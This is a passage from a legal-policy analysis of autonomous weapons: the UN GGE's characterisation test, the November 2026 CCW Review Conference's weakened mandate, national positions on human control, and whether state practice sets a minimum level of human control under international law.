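The test is therefore what a weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended or how its user operates it. The chair recorded this understanding before the adoption. On that reading, the drones in case C would still be autonomous weapons even if the commander ordered them to wait for approval, as long as they could strike without it. The definitions used earlier would class drones operated that way as semi-autonomous. The GGE's test makes it harder for an army to avoid future rules by pointing to an approval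 setting that it could switch off, but the test may also cover many weapons that always have a person in charge.

Aurel Sari, an international lawyer, calls the result a mixed success in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Earlier drafts required "functionally integrated" components, which tied the characterisation to parts a weapon cannot work without. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, for example, but the battery can fire without it. The chair thought the replacement phrase, "operating together", meant the same thing. Sari doubts this because the new phrase can describe a much looser combination.

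His example is a network in which one sensor finds a possible target, an analytical program checks it and a weapon somewhere else fires. The parts doing each task may change from one strike to the next, so it may not be possible to say in advance what "the system" consists of. Read literally, the word "capable" could cover individual sensors and programs merely because they might contribute to an autonomous strike. States might then have to put them through the weapons reviews that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires, and Sari finds it unclear whether anyone intended this.

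His point also affects human judgement. A person can assess a munition with one sensor and one warhead fairly well before launch. But if the sensor, program and weapon can all change during the operation, the person who activates the network may not know which combination will carry out the strike, so they cannot rely on tests of any single combination.

The other uncertain boundary is between a class of targets and a "specific group of targets". In the chair's account, a specific group is one that the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. A weapon that chooses which objects to attack within a general category still falls within the characterisation, even if the user chose the category. Military lorries near a town are a general category, so case C is covered. The chair's account is less helpful for the earlier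 example of a brigade that sends drones after a tank formation its scouts have spotted. The brigade has identified a formation, but if the tanks scatter and the drones find a tank from another unit, that tank is not part of the group that a person chose.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's 128 parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the report. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, names Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as leading a push to finish within one year.

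The conference could decide only by consensus. According to Løvold, who favours pursuing a treaty elsewhere, the wording became weaker as its supporters tried to win over Russia and the United States.

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiations on a "framework protocol" |
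| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

In their final decision, the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks will continue until 2028. The states have not decided whether the instrument will be binding. They might still adopt it as a protocol to the CCW, but any party can block this.

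During the week, delegates argued over whether a protocol would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing rules, with new ones only "where necessary", and the conference ended without settling the question. A protocol would codify a requirement of human control only if that requirement is already law. Otherwise, the protocol would create the requirement, and states outside the protocol would not be bound by it.

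### Who decides how much control is enough

The governments that opposed a binding mandate do not claim that attacks can proceed without any human involvement. Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that human control is an important element in ensuring compliance with IHL. It added that each state should choose the specific forms and methods of control, that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could have considerable humanitarian advantages. Under this position, a government that chooses too little control breaks international law only if that choice leads to a breach of another rule, such as the duty to take precautions.

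The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 works much like "context-appropriate" in the GGE's drafts, but has never included the word "control". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the directive also requires weapons to complete engagements within a time frame that matches the intentions of commanders and operators, and to be robust enough to minimise failures that could lead to unintended engagements.

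These are useful safeguards, and a weapon without a live supervisor could meet them. The munition in case B completes its search in two hours, as its user intended. The directive also covers non-lethal force, so it is broader than the GGE's characterisation in that respect (see the annotated text in CNAS, 2023). The 2023 version appears to remain in force, although the White House ordered an update.

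China has put more emphasis on whether people can stop a weapon. In a 2022 working paper for the GGE, it listed five characteristics of unacceptable autonomous weapons. One is that nobody can end the weapon's operation once it has started, and others include indiscriminate killing and an ability to learn beyond what humans expect. Acceptable weapons stay under human control, and people can suspend them at any time. The five characteristics apparently have to occur together, so the paper does not clearly require live supervision. The munition in case B is not acceptable in China's sense because it cannot be called off, but it is not clearly unacceptable either because it lacks some of the other characteristics. Many real weapons would also fall between the two categories.

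In 2026 China's public statements were mostly about procedure. China welcomed the GGE's report and called for the next mandate to be one that all parties could accept.

Support for negotiations has grown quickly. In September 2025, Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument. A year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). These states do not all want the same amount of human control. Austria says that humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons, while Panama was willing to give up its preferred wording on human control to reach a consensus. Their agreement that a treaty is desirable is therefore little guide to what it would require of the supervisor in case C.

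### What this practice proves about existing law

States' statements and conduct can help to interpret a treaty or contribute to a rule of customary international law.

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires interpreters to take into account any later agreement between a treaty's parties about its meaning, and later practice that establishes such an agreement. The case for treating the GGE's report as an agreement of this kind about Article 57 of Additional Protocol I is weak, because the report came from the parties to a different convention, and some of them, including the United States and Türkiye, have never joined the Protocol. Denmark, which supported the report, noted the day before its adoption that the recommendations were not binding treaty text. The report is better evidence of which readings governments consider reasonable, and it shows that these include indirect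 control before an attack.

Customary law does not set a fixed minimum either. States have no general practice of supervising every autonomous weapon until it strikes, as their use of mines and munitions like the Harpy shows. Navies do supervise ships' guns, but that practice does not establish a legal requirement, because they have good military reasons to keep an operator at the console, such as avoiding hits on their own aircraft. The American directive is also poor evidence of custom, because it does not show that the Pentagon believes international law requires what it orders its forces to do.

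Large votes in the UN General Assembly do little to change this. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports broad backing, but a government can vote for such a resolution because it thinks the law is inadequate or unclear, or because it wants talks to continue. International courts also pay particular attention to the practice of states whose interests a rule specially affects. These presumably include the countries that build and use autonomous weapons, several of which resist a fixed rule.

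Military manuals can be stronger evidence, since governments write them to tell their own forces what the law requires. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* cites Denmark's manual to support the view that attackers must verify the particular person or object they attack. On this view, an attacker who knows that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives must still verify that the object a sensor has detected is a launcher and not a civilian vehicle. The article also cites the ICRC's 1958 draft rules, which similarly required attackers to make sure that objectives were "duly identified".

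One manual and an old draft take this position, which is not enough to establish general practice. If most manuals took it, that would be a serious problem for the view that a commander may approve a class of targets and leave the rest to the weapon. A duty to verify a particular object also does not settle whether a person has to look at it.

State practice is more useful as evidence against the opposite extreme, that the law requires no human intervention. Russia, Israel and the United States oppose requiring a fixed level of human control, but all three describe human judgement or control as part of how these weapons should operate. If a government released the munition in case B over villages nobody had studied, and explained that the software would deal with whatever it found, the three states' public positions would not support it.
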